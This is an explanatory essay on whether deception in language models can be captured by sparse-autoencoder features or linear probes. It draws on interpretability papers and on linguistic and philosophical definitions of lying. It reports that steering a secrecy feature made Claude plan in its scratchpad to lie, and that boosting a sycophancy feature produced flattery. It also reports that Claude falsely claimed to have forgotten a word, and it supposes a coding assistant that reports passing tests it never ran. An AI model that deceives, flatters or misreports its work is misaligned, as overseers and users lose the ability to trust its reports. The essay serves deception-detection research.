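# Can safety-relevant concepts like deception be decomposed into discrete semantic features?

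## What it means for a concept to be a single feature in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network, and auditing is one of its practical uses. An auditor cannot always tell from a language model's replies whether it is deceiving a user, because a successful deception reads like an honest answer. The auditor may instead look through patterns that researchers have extracted from the model's internal activity and find one labelled "deception". If that pattern were active whenever the model deceived someone, and only then, the auditor could detect deception by measuring that pattern alone.

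Whether deception can be decomposed into discrete features depends on what kind of concept it is. Since the 1960s, linguists have argued about how word meanings are structured. Some hold that a word's meaning breaks down into semantic components, such as "the speaker believes it false". Others hold that it centres on a typical case, which other cases resemble more or less closely, or that it has no parts at all. Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that the catalogues of features extracted from language models strongly suggest the theory of components, which Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor defended in 1963. On that theory, the meaning of "king" inside a model might be a combination of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. Whether "deceive" breaks down in the same way affects what an auditor should look for.

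### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. This vector is a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number. A direction is also a vector in this space. A text's score on a direction is the dot product of its activation vector and the direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

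In some layers, each number in the activations is the output of one neuron, but most neurons don't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept its own direction across many neurons.

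Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the assumption behind this, the linear representation hypothesis, as a sum:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

Here f(x) is the activation vector for the text x, each aᵢ is the direction for one concept, and zᵢ(x) is how strongly that concept is present in the text.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. With more than d, some must overlap, as in the picture of five directions sharing a plane in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Overlap is harmful because a text containing one concept also scores a little on others. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, randomly chosen directions barely overlap, and Garg and colleagues use this to prove how many concepts a layer can store. If no text contains more than k concepts at once,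 and any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, then the other concepts in a text can disturb the reading of any one concept by at most ε. Random directions meet this overlap condition once the number of neurons reaches roughly k² log m, where m is the number of concepts stored. So for a fixed k, the number of stored concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The number of neurons needed grows much faster with k than with m, and Garg and colleagues also prove that the factor of k² is nearly unavoidable when concepts are read by dot product.

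This proves that there is room, but not that trained models use it this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's hypotheses. The most direct support that Bricken and colleagues cite is earlier work on toy networks, in which superposition arose during training when each concept appeared in only a few of the examples.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

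If the sum above is right, the job is to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that attempts this. Its encoder takes an activation vector and computes one number zᵢ for each entry in a large dictionary: it takes the dot product with a learned vector, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Its decoder multiplies each zᵢ by a learned direction aᵢ and adds up the products, which gives the approximation

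f(x) ≈ Σ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

The approximation as written leaves out a constant vector that is the same for all texts. Training adjusts both the encoder and the directions to reduce the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the zᵢ. This penalty acts as the sparsity limit by pushing most of the zᵢ to zero for any given text. Some newer designs instead keep a fixed number of the largest zᵢ. A dictionary feature is a learned direction together with the encoder's rule for how strongly it activates.

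A layer with two neurons shows why sparsity matters. Suppose it holds three concepts, with directions evenly spaced around a circle: secrecy at (1, 0), cooking at (−0.5, 0.87) and football at (−0.5, −0.87). A text about secrecy, at strength 2, has the activation vector (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The encoder sets the negatives to zero and returns 2, 0, 0. The decoder then rebuilds (2, 0) exactly, even though the layer holds three concepts in two dimensions.

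Superposition works only while few concepts are active together. For a text about a secret recipe, with secrecy and cooking both at strength 2, the vectors add up to (1, 1.73). The encoder returns 1, 1, 0, so it finds the right concepts but at half their true strength. For a text about a football club's secret recipe, with all three concepts at strength 2, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and the encoder can't detect any of them.

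The vector (2, 0) can be described exactly as two parts secrecy, or as three parts secrecy, one part cooking and one part football. The strengths add up to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour the first.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without any reference to meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering some intended structure is a separate matter. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be duplicates, and many words can be rebuilt by recombining them, but no column is part of any word's meaning. Similarly, an SAE's success in rebuilding activation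 vectors from its directions doesn't show that it has found the parts of a concept. The evidence in favour of dictionary features is that people can often make sense of them.

Researchers work out what a feature means after finding it. The most common method, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls MaxAct, is to collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and summarise what they share, often with another language model writing the summary. These labels can be wrong. Grindrod used the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published to look up the features active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. One feature's automatic label described physical actions involving force or effort, but its strongest examples were verbs used with body parts ("his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut"). Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label that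 rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They ask for predictions about unseen texts, including hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept but lack it. For a feature labelled "deception", these would include honest mistakes, fiction and sarcasm.

### Probes, steering and AUROC

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can use a linear probe instead of a dictionary. The researcher collects texts labelled honest or deceptive and fits a direction b on which the deceptive ones score higher. In the simplest version, b is the average activation vector of the deceptive texts minus that of the honest ones.

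The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest statements score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.76 for a 2023 detector that asked models unrelated follow-up questions after a goal-directed lie. AUROC measures only ranking, so an auditor still has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm.

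A probe direction can classify well without being a dictionary feature. If f(x) ≈ Σ zᵢ(x)aᵢ, then the probe's score b·f(x) is approximately Σ zᵢ(x)(b·aᵢ), a sum of feature activations, each weighted by the feature's overlap with b. The weight may be concentrated on one feature or spread thinly across hundreds, and the probe can have a high AUROC in either case. It can also have a high AUROC because it detects something else that differed between the labelled sets, such as a hostile tone.

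Even for a single concept, the best direction for measuring it can differ from the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts, *cat* and *happy*, whose directions overlap. If *cat* is (1, 0) and *happy* is (0.6, 0.8), a text with *cat* at 1 and *happy* at 2 has the activation vector (2.2, 1.6). Scoring this vector on the *cat* direction gives 2.2 instead of 1, because *happy* adds 1.2 to the score. The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, since it is at right angles to *happy*.

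Steering, the complementary operation, adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector while the model is running, or fixes ("clamps") a dictionary feature at a chosen strength, to see how the output changes. If the output changes as expected, that is evidence, though weaker than it looks, that the direction has a causal effect and is not just correlated with the concept. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several representations of refusal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an edit along one direction changed the answer through a route that the model did not use before the intervention. One part of the direction tracked the concept but had no path to the output, and the edit worked by activating another part that had a path but was normally dormant.

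It is not settled whether dictionary features or directions computed from examples work better. Anthropic's researchers compared the two using the same few examples, and the computed directions usually failed to steer the model as expected. Lamsiyah and colleagues review a benchmark with the opposite result. A difference of averages scored 84.5 at controlling the language a model answers in, while an SAE-based method scored 42.3, although the two used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known in advance, and using SAEs for discovery and for comparison across many questions. Deception seems to be a known target, but an auditor also wants to learn what the detector responds to, and a probe direction by itself doesn't come with an explanation.

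### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

The comparison by Anthropic's researchers comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the work that did most to raise hopes of a readable deception feature. The paper, published in May, presented three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. Bricken and colleagues had worked with a one-layer model eight months earlier, and nobody knew whether the method would scale. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all learned from one layer in the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token.

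They included features for secrecy, influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time while hiding strength, and sycophantic praise. Steering with these features worked, at least in the published examples. When the secrecy feature was clamped to five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. Clamping the sycophantic-praise feature to the same multiple of its own maximum made Claude heap compliments on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

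Some of the reported results give an auditor reason to be less confident. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent may lie outside the dictionary. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues mainly tested whether the concept was present when a feature was strongly active, and for the features they checked it nearly always was. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when the concept is present. An auditor needs that measurement, because an inactive feature is reassuring only if it seldom misses the concept. A general feature can also be inactive because a more specific one activates in its place (feature absorption).

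### Deception as a topic and deception as an act

The texts that most strongly activated these features were excerpts from film dialogue, forum posts and news. For the treacherous turns feature, they included text about companies that break promises after an acquisition. For the influence and manipulation feature, they included a question about how to stay on a boss's radar. These texts are about deceit or something close to it, but an auditor wants to know whether the model itself is deceiving anyone.

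A model that summarises *Othello* writes about deception without deceiving anyone. A coding assistant that reports passing tests it never ran has deceived its user without mentioning deception. A dictionary feature for the topic of deception would activate in the first case but might not in the second. Templeton and colleagues warned of this, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. The training data for their dictionaries also contained no conversations between a human and an assistant, which is where a model would deceive a user.

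One experiment shows that a feature's topic may be only loosely related to what the model does. Researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though it cannot do this. From the features active just before the reply, they picked one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The two features had quite different labels, neither of them "deception", but clamping either one corrected the same false statement.

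It is unclear whether that untruth was a lie. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes is false. Cooney and colleagues apply this definition strictly, so a model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Deception is broader and includes misleading truths, omissions and acts that create false beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from conditioned responses. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to affect what Alice believes. On their account, a model believes something if attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. This is hard to establish for models that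 slip into role-play and whose apparent beliefs shift with the prompt.

### Four things a dictionary might contain

Suppose an auditor had a good dictionary of features and a reliable set of deceptive cases. The features active across those cases could form several patterns, four of which correspond to positions about word meaning. The table applies each to a poker player who bluffs and a seller who hides a fault in a car, using invented labels.

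| Possible finding | Active for the bluff | Active for the hidden fault | What the auditor would watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dictionary feature for the whole concept | "deception" | "deception" | A single number |
| A small fixed set of component features | "knows the truth", "wants the other to believe otherwise" | The same two | Whether the whole set is active together |
| A graded weighted sum of components | Several components, some strongly | An overlapping selection, some weakly | A weighted total, with a threshold somewhere |
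| Many narrow features | "bluffing at cards" | "concealed defects in goods" | A long list that may be incomplete |

If a concept has no parts, one would expect a single feature to represent it. A fixed set of features matches the theory of semantic components, in which removing any component means the case is no longer deception. For example, a seller who makes a false claim without knowing the truth has made an honest mistake. If the concept is a weighted sum of features, removing one only lowers the total, as one would expect if cases of deception cluster around a typical example, or prototype. If many narrow features represent the concept, the cases need not have anything in common, and a detector built on bluffs could miss concealed defects entirely.

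Smith and colleagues call a single feature the easiest possible case, but they don't assume it will hold. For the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception, they expect by default that each kind has a separate mechanism, which would put those kinds in the table's last row. They also describe a possibility the table doesn't cover. A chess program may often play discovered attacks without having any internal representation of a discovered attack, because it finds each one through a new search of the possible moves. If deception arose in a model that way, there might be no dictionary feature, or set of features, that corresponds to it.

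One can't tell these patterns apart using probe results alone, because any linear probe is a weighted sum of dictionary features. One also has to check which features have the most weight and whether the same ones recur from case to case. The number of features found for a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary, since a larger dictionary may replace a broad feature with several narrow ones (feature splitting). Grindrod drew 25 features at random from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and they included features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, sports injuries and aviation regulations. He argues that once a dictionary has more entries than the language has words, nothing pushes its features towards being basic building blocks.

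### The step from speakers to networks

Theories of word meaning are about people, so using them to make predictions about a feature dictionary requires assuming that a model trained on human text groups cases roughly as speakers do. A reasonable argument for this assumption is that people write differently about lies than about mistakes, so a network predicts their next word better if its activations separate the two. The distributional hypothesis makes a similar assumption about vocabulary, that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings, and the success of language models supports it.

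Deception may still not correspond to a single feature. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, and stress that a network's concepts need not match any category that humans can name. Many dictionary features follow grammar, code syntax or document format, which help the model predict text but aren't part of a word's meaning. A readable dictionary also doesn't prove that the model learned the grouping. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which, in several settings, sparse autoencoders scored about as well on aggregate interpretability measures when the model's weights were randomised as when they were trained.

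Grindrod raises the difficulty that dictionary features contribute more or less strongly, while many semantic components seem to be all or nothing. It is hard to know what "king" would mean with *royal* at half strength. Half strength makes more sense for "the speaker believes it false", where it could mean doubt. But a half-strength activation could equally reflect interference from an overlapping direction, and we can't tell which from the activation value alone.

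The assumption is weakest for the model's own replies, which is where an auditor most needs it. Training on human text is much more likely to teach a model to distinguish lying human characters from honest ones than to distinguish its own lies from its honest replies. A prediction that holds for stories about liars therefore needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to a model that lies.

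## What componential analysis, semantic primitives and atomism say about "lie" and "deceive"

The theory of semantic components makes a more specific prediction about deception than other theories of word meaning do, because it requires a list of the parts that make up the concept. It is difficult to agree on which parts belong on that list.

### Kinship terms and "bachelor"

Componential analysis describes a word by marking each of a set of components as present (+), absent (−) or unspecified (0). Kinship was an early subject. Floyd Lounsbury published a semantic analysis of the kinship terms of Pawnee, a Native American language, in 1956. In English, three components are enough to tell six kinship terms apart:

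| Word | Male | One generation above | In the direct line of descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| father | + | + | + |
| mother | − | + | + |
| uncle | + | + | − |
| aunt | − | + | − |
| brother | + | − | − |
| sister | − | − | − |

The same component, *male*, separates "father" from "mother", "uncle" from "aunt" and "brother" from "sister". If a language model represented these words by their components, one dictionary feature for *male* would activate on "father", "uncle" and "brother", and no word would need a feature of its own.

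Katz and Fodor, in *Structure of a Semantic Theory*, proposed dictionary entries along these lines for a whole language. One of their examples is "bachelor", which can mean a man who has never married, a young knight serving under another knight's banner, the holder of a first degree, or a young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. Each sense is a path down a tree. The top branches separate (Human) from (Animal), and (Male) appears lower on every path except the degree holder's. They called these reusable components semantic markers, and they used the term "distinguisher" for whatever remains at the end of a path, such as the details about the seal.

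If a linguist deletes the contrast between (Male) and (Female), "aunt" and "uncle" become synonyms, as do "bride" and "groom", "cow" and "bull" and every similar pair. Deleting the distinguisher for the seal removes only one sense of "bachelor" and its links to any synonyms.

An auditor would want a dictionary feature that activates only on deception, but such a feature would resemble a distinguisher, the part of a meaning that Katz and Fodor's theory doesn't try to explain. Features that resemble the parts it does explain would also activate on many other concepts.

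Katz and Fodor also decided what counts as a marker by whether it helps to explain how people understand sentences. "Light" can describe colour or weight, but in "light enough to carry" the other words rule out colour, and on their theory only markers can be used to rule out a meaning in this way. Sparse autoencoders don't use this criterion, so their features need not match the markers.

"Bachelor" may also be unusually easy to define. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, accepted that it has an explicit definition, but thought that the overwhelming majority of general names do not. Bolinger (1965), in *The atomization of meaning*, had already criticised semantic markers soon after Katz and Fodor introduced them.

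### The philosophers' conditions for lying and deceiving

Most work on defining "lie" has come from philosophers. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

Each condition excludes some cases. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may deceive people but isn't lying, because they make no statement. An academic who books a table as "Dr", hoping the restaurant will take her for a rich physician, has told the truth, and philosophers call this a palter. If two criminals know the FBI is tapping their phone, and one tells the other a false time for a pick-up, he is trying to deceive the agents but isn't lying to them, because he isn't addressing them. The fourth condition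 excludes novelists and actors.

The traditional definition of lying doesn't require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition Ibbieta has lied, although his statement was true and didn't deceive the guards about where the comrade was.

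On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without making a statement, or by making a true one. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success. Philosophers have broadened the definition in several ways, most commonly to include causing someone to keep a false belief they already have. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also count hiding the truth, for example by removing a section of a newspaper so that someone won't learn of an earthquake. Others reply that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken.

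Whether someone has been deceived also seems to depend on how the false belief came about. An author who makes readers believe in vampires by writing a book of fake evidence has deceived them, but a surgeon who gives a patient the same belief by operating on his brain has not deceived him.

The table lists these definitions as components. The entries for "bluff" and "honest mistake" are extrapolated from the philosophers' conditions. "Honest mistake" here means a false statement made in good faith, and "mislead" means, as some philosophers use it, causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not.

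| Word | Makes a statement | Believes it false | It is false | Intends a false belief | A false belief results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lie | + | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| palter | + | − | − | + | 0 |
| mislead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| deceive | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| bluff | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| honest mistake | + | − | + | − | 0 |

Lying isn't a kind of deceiving in this table, because a lie that nobody believes deceives no one. The entry for "bluff" fits any attempt to deceive, so it also needs a distinguisher, perhaps pretending to be in a strong position. Only the intention to create a false belief has a plus for lying, paltering, deceiving and bluffing, so it is the obvious component for an auditor to look for.

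### Does a liar have to intend to deceive?

Philosophers also dispute that component, the intention to deceive, more than any other. Thomas Carson describes a witness who gives false testimony because he fears the defendant's associates. The evidence against the defendant is overwhelming, and the witness doesn't intend anyone to believe him. He still seems to be lying. If so, lying doesn't require an intention to deceive.

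A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" believes this is false, but intends the visitor to understand only that Madam would rather not see him. Most defenders of the traditional definition say he isn't lying, because he doesn't intend the visitor to believe what he literally says.

Philosophers who don't require an intention to deceive therefore need another condition to exclude the servant. Carson proposes that a liar warrants the truth of the statement, that is, explicitly or implicitly guarantees that it is true. Others require an assertion. It isn't clear that Carson's proposal covers the witness in his own example. He accepts that two hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits aren't lying, because neither is guaranteeing anything. If everyone in the courtroom knows that the testimony is false, the witness doesn't seem to be guaranteeing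 anything either.

Neither example settles whether lying requires an intention to deceive. The servant's words may have become a euphemism, so that he isn't stating what he appears to state, and the witness may be doing something deceptive after all. Whether lying requires this intention affects what a detector should look for. The definition that Cooney and colleagues apply to language models doesn't mention an intention to deceive, so a detector for that intention could miss some of what they count as lies.

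Carson also weakens the second condition. He thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement or believes it is probably false. If he is right, even the component that seems most binary has to cover degrees of doubt.

### Wierzbicka's explication of "lie"

Anna Wierzbicka's theory, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, also breaks meanings into parts, but its parts are the meanings of ordinary words. These parts, called semantic primes, are word meanings that exist in every language and that nobody can define in simpler terms without circularity. Examples include I, SOMEONE, THINK, KNOW, WANT, SAY, BECAUSE, NOT and BAD. Wierzbicka proposed 13 primes in 1972, and Goddard's *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives* (1998) lists nearly 60.

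An explication paraphrases a word using only primes and words already defined by them. The one for "lie" comes from Wierzbicka (1990), in *‘Prototypes save’*, and has four lines, which run roughly as follows:

1. One person said something to another. This covers the philosophers' statement and addressee.
2. The speaker knew that it wasn't true. Since nobody can know that a true statement is untrue, Ibbieta isn't lying here, although he is on the traditional definition.
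3. The speaker said it because he or she wanted the other person to think it was true. This is the intention to deceive, so Carson's witness isn't lying either.
4. People consider it bad to do this.

Peeters (2018), in *(White) lies and (pieux) mensonges*, argues for dropping the fourth line because one can say without contradiction that John lied to Mary and was right to do so. Wierzbicka's own 2006 version leaves it out. The line affects borderline cases. Wierzbicka had argued that an insincere "How nice to see you!" isn't really a lie, because lies are bad and such remarks are not. Peeters points out that without the fourth line this argument fails, and such remarks count as lies. His case seems stronger, and dropping the line suits an auditor, who would like to detect a lie without first deciding whether it was wrong.

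The second and third lines depend on the word "true", which in 1998 was only a candidate for Goddard's list.

"Lie" is not universal on this theory. Peeters notes that Russian has two common verbs close to "lie", though neither matches it exactly. *Lgat'* is a conscious and strongly condemned distortion of the truth, while *vrat'* is milder and can be done for entertainment. In Bislama, a creole spoken in Vanuatu, the nearest verb is *giaman*, which refers to something common and sometimes necessary. So if this theory held for a model trained on many languages, its features for KNOW and SAY would apply to all of them, but a feature for exactly what English speakers call lying would not.

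### Objections to primitives and Goddard's replies

The linguist Roy Harris objected that definitions never end, because each defining word needs its own definition. Goddard replies that this is the argument for primitives, since definitions have to stop at words that need no definition if they are to explain anything. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole had already made this argument in 1662.

A more damaging complaint is that researchers' primitives are often technical terms in disguise. Susan Carey objected to abstract components such as /tertiary/, which one linguist had used to analyse "thick" and "thin", because no child learning those words could be expected to have them. Melissa Bowerman made a similar point about "support", a supposed primitive behind the word "on". The English word covers support from any direction, but the nearest German verb, *stützen*, covers only support from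 below. Goddard agrees with both about these examples, but answers that Wierzbicka's primes are everyday words, which children use early and which researchers have looked for in many languages. Bowerman's objection also seems to apply to the labels on dictionary features, since these are usually words of one language.

Goddard also says that a non-circular definition would refute a proposed prime, as would a language with no way to express it. He rules out ON for both reasons, since it can be defined through touching and staying in place, and Cantonese apparently has no term that unambiguously conveys it. He adds that the whole system would be in doubt if several sets of primes worked equally well and there were no grounds for choosing between them. An auditor could apply the same test to two dictionaries trained on the same layer.

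The most important objection here is about how people process words. If "bachelor" were made of parts, one might expect people to take longer to understand it than to understand a simple word, but experiments in the 1970s found no such delay. Goddard replies that the theory's proponents never claimed that people take words apart as they listen, and that people handle complex meanings as ready-made chunks.

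This is a reasonable defence of primes as a theory of meaning, but it weakens any prediction about a network, because activations reflect processing. If people can use "lie" as a chunk without retrieving its parts, a model might do the same. An auditor who found no features for KNOW or WANT active when a model lied would then learn little about whether the explication is correct.

### Fodor's attack on definitions

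Jerry Fodor, who wrote the 1963 paper with Katz, later became a leading opponent of definitions. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) retell his attempt to define the verb "paint". The obvious definition is to cover something with paint, but an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders with paint without painting them. If we require an agent, someone who kicks a bucket of paint over his shoes would count as painting them. If the agent must do it intentionally, Michelangelo would count as painting the Sistine Chapel's ceiling, when he instead painted a picture on it. If covering the surface must be the agent's main intention, Michelangelo would count as painting his brush every time he dipped it.

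Laurence and Margolis suggest that the last example may be just odd to say, not false. Still, the history of "lie" looks similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists 17 definitions of lying and seven of deceiving, many of which revise an earlier definition to handle a counterexample.

Fodor also had experimental evidence. *Against definitions* (Fodor, Garrett and colleagues, 1980) tested one proposed definition, that "kill" means "cause to die". If that is right, "Mary" is the subject of "die" in the underlying structure of "John killed Mary". People should then judge "John" and "Mary" to be less closely related in that sentence than in "John hit Mary". People's judgements showed no such difference.

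*In defense of definitions* (Pitt, 1999) argues that the test may have been unable to detect differences that come from definitions. The researchers had first shown that it could detect differences between sentences such as "John wanted an apple" and "John ate an apple", but by their own account, those differences don't come from definitions. Goddard has a simpler explanation for a similar result with "break". If breaking something includes doing something to it, the object should seem as closely related to the subject as it does with "bite".

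### Atomism

Fodor's alternative was conceptual atomism, the view that the concepts behind words have no internal structure (Horsey 2006, *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*). The name is confusing because Katz and Fodor's 1963 paper had used "atomic concepts" for the *parts* of a word's meaning. Begley traces Katz's long use of the analogy with atoms in physics. The later Fodor instead treated the whole concept LIE as an atom.

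An atomic concept can't get its meaning from parts, and Fodor proposed that it gets it from causes. The concept DOG is about dogs because dogs cause people to think DOG. A large cat on a dark road may cause the same thought, but only because dogs do, whereas dogs would cause it even if cats didn't. No particular belief about dogs is part of the concept. The same account of LIE would explain how two philosophers can disagree about Carson's witness and still be thinking about the same thing.

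Fodor concluded that most word-sized concepts, even CARBURETOR, must be innate. He held that learning a concept means building it out of concepts one already has, and that these have no parts to build them from. This would be a serious problem for applying atomism to a network whose weights start out random.

Laurence and Margolis reply that people can learn concepts that have no parts. A learner needs some mechanism that reliably connects the concept to the right things in the world. The mechanism may rely on many beliefs, and on different beliefs in different people, without any of them becoming part of the concept. A network might work similarly. Its earlier layers could use hundreds of cues to detect deception and pass the result on as a single direction. The cues would explain when the feature activates without being part of its meaning.

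The best argument against atomism is that treating meanings as made of parts explains a lot. Pitt's example is "father". If "father" means "male parent", that explains why the two expressions are synonyms, why "male father" is redundant, and why "Bob is a father" entails "Bob is male". An atomist can give a separate rule for each of these facts, but has no common explanation for them.

The argument seems strong for "father" and weaker for "lie". Most people would agree that if Eve lied to Sam, she didn't believe what she told him. They would agree less about whether she meant to deceive him. Pitt's position can accommodate this, because he doesn't think every word whose meaning has parts has a definition. Anything blue is coloured, but no second component can be added to "coloured" to get "blue". "Lie" may be similar. If so, an auditor could find some of its real component features, but no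 combination of them would pick out exactly the lies.

### The same components arranged differently

A list of components leaves out how they fit together. "My parent's sister" and "my sister's parent" use the same two relations, but the first is my aunt and the second is usually my own mother or father. The table of kinship terms avoids this problem only because its columns describe each relative as a whole.

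Definitions of lying depend heavily on such arrangements. Suppose that Anna is selling Ben a car and tells him that the brakes are sound.

| Component | Anna lies | Anna reassures Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone says that the brakes are sound | Anna | Anna |
| Someone believes that they are sound | Ben | Anna |
| Someone believes that they are faulty | Anna | Ben |
| Someone wants the other to believe that they are sound | Anna | Anna |

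In the first case Anna is lying to a trusting buyer, and in the second she is sincerely trying to persuade a suspicious one. The list of components in the left-hand column is the same for both.

Suppose a model has one direction for each component, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and all four are active at strength 1. The activation vector is *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* in both cases, so no probe or more complicated detector that reads only this vector can tell the cases apart.

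Goddard insists that explications are short texts with a grammar rather than bundles of features. Pitt makes a related point with "polygon", which he defines as a closed rectilinear plane figure. A polygon is a kind of plane figure but not a kind of rectilinear thing, and simply conjoining the parts loses that distinction.

A model could get round the problem by having separate features for "the speaker believes it false" and "the hearer believes it false", but the number of possible features quadruples with each layer of belief or desire. One layer allows four combinations, because there are two people and two attitudes, believing and wanting. "The speaker wants the hearer to believe it" has two layers, which allow 16. Some philosophers think a liar may only want the hearer to believe that the speaker believes the statement, which takes three layers and allows 64. In Paul Faulkner's definition,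 the liar wants the hearer to recognise that the speaker wants to be believed, which takes four layers and allows 256. That is still a small number for a dictionary with millions of entries, but training would have to supply enough examples of each combination for the model to learn it.

Alternatively, the model could store the arrangement by position, recording Anna's belief at the token for her name and Ben's at the token for his. The same feature, "believes the brakes are faulty", would then mean different things at different tokens. An auditor who averaged activations over the whole conversation would lose this information.

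### What each theory predicts for a sparse dictionary

The predictions in this table are extrapolations, and they assume that a model's features follow the structure of word meanings.

| Theory | What should be active when someone deceives | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Componential analysis | A small set of features, such as "intends a false belief", most of which also serve other concepts | One feature that covers very different deceptions, with no component features active alongside it |
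| Natural Semantic Metalanguage | Features for very general meanings such as KNOW, WANT and NOT, plus some record of who knows and wants what | No trace of these meanings, or no record of how they fit together |
| Atomism | One feature for "deceive", and others for "lie" and "bluff" | Component features only, with nothing for the whole concept |

A researcher could compare componential analysis and atomism, the first and last rows, using pairs of stories that differ in one fact. For example, a seller might deny a fault she knows about in one story and deny the same fault without knowing about it in the other. Componential analysis predicts that "believes it false" and "intends a false belief" will be active only in the first story, while "makes a statement" will be active in both. Atomism predicts that a feature for "lie" will be active only in the first. Both predictions could hold, because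 an atomist also expects a model to have features for BELIEVE and FALSE as separate concepts. The theories differ on whether there is also a feature for "lie" as a whole, and whether it adds anything to the components.

The Natural Semantic Metalanguage is the least encouraging theory for an auditor. Its primitives KNOW, WANT and SAY are as relevant to promising, warning and teaching as to lying, so a list of active features would hardly help distinguish lying from the others. Nearly all the useful information would be in how the primitives are arranged, which the list omits. Goddard's reply about chunks also makes this theory the hardest to test in this way.

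Atomism best fits the hope for a single deception feature, but such a feature might detect less than an auditor wants. Atomism gives each word its own concept, so the feature for "deceive" need not activate on an unsuccessful lie or bluff. It is also a theory of what it takes to think *about* something. A person can have the concept DECEIVE without deceiving anyone, and on Fodor's causal account other people's deceptions are enough to give the concept its content. An atomic deception feature might therefore activate when deception is the topic but not when the model itself deceives.

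## How people judge lies: experiments on prototypes and family resemblance

Componential analysis treats a definition as a list of conditions, and a word applies only to cases that meet all of them. In the 1970s psychologists and linguists developed an alternative, in which a case can fail some conditions and still belong to the category, though less clearly. "Lie" seems to suit this approach, since people hesitate over whether cases such as Carson's frightened witness count as lies.

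### Family resemblance and prototypes

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess and tennis have a winner, but patience has no opponent, and a child bouncing a ball against a wall can neither win nor lose. He concluded that games overlap in various ways without having any one thing in common. He called this family resemblance, because relatives may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking without any one trait being common to the whole family.

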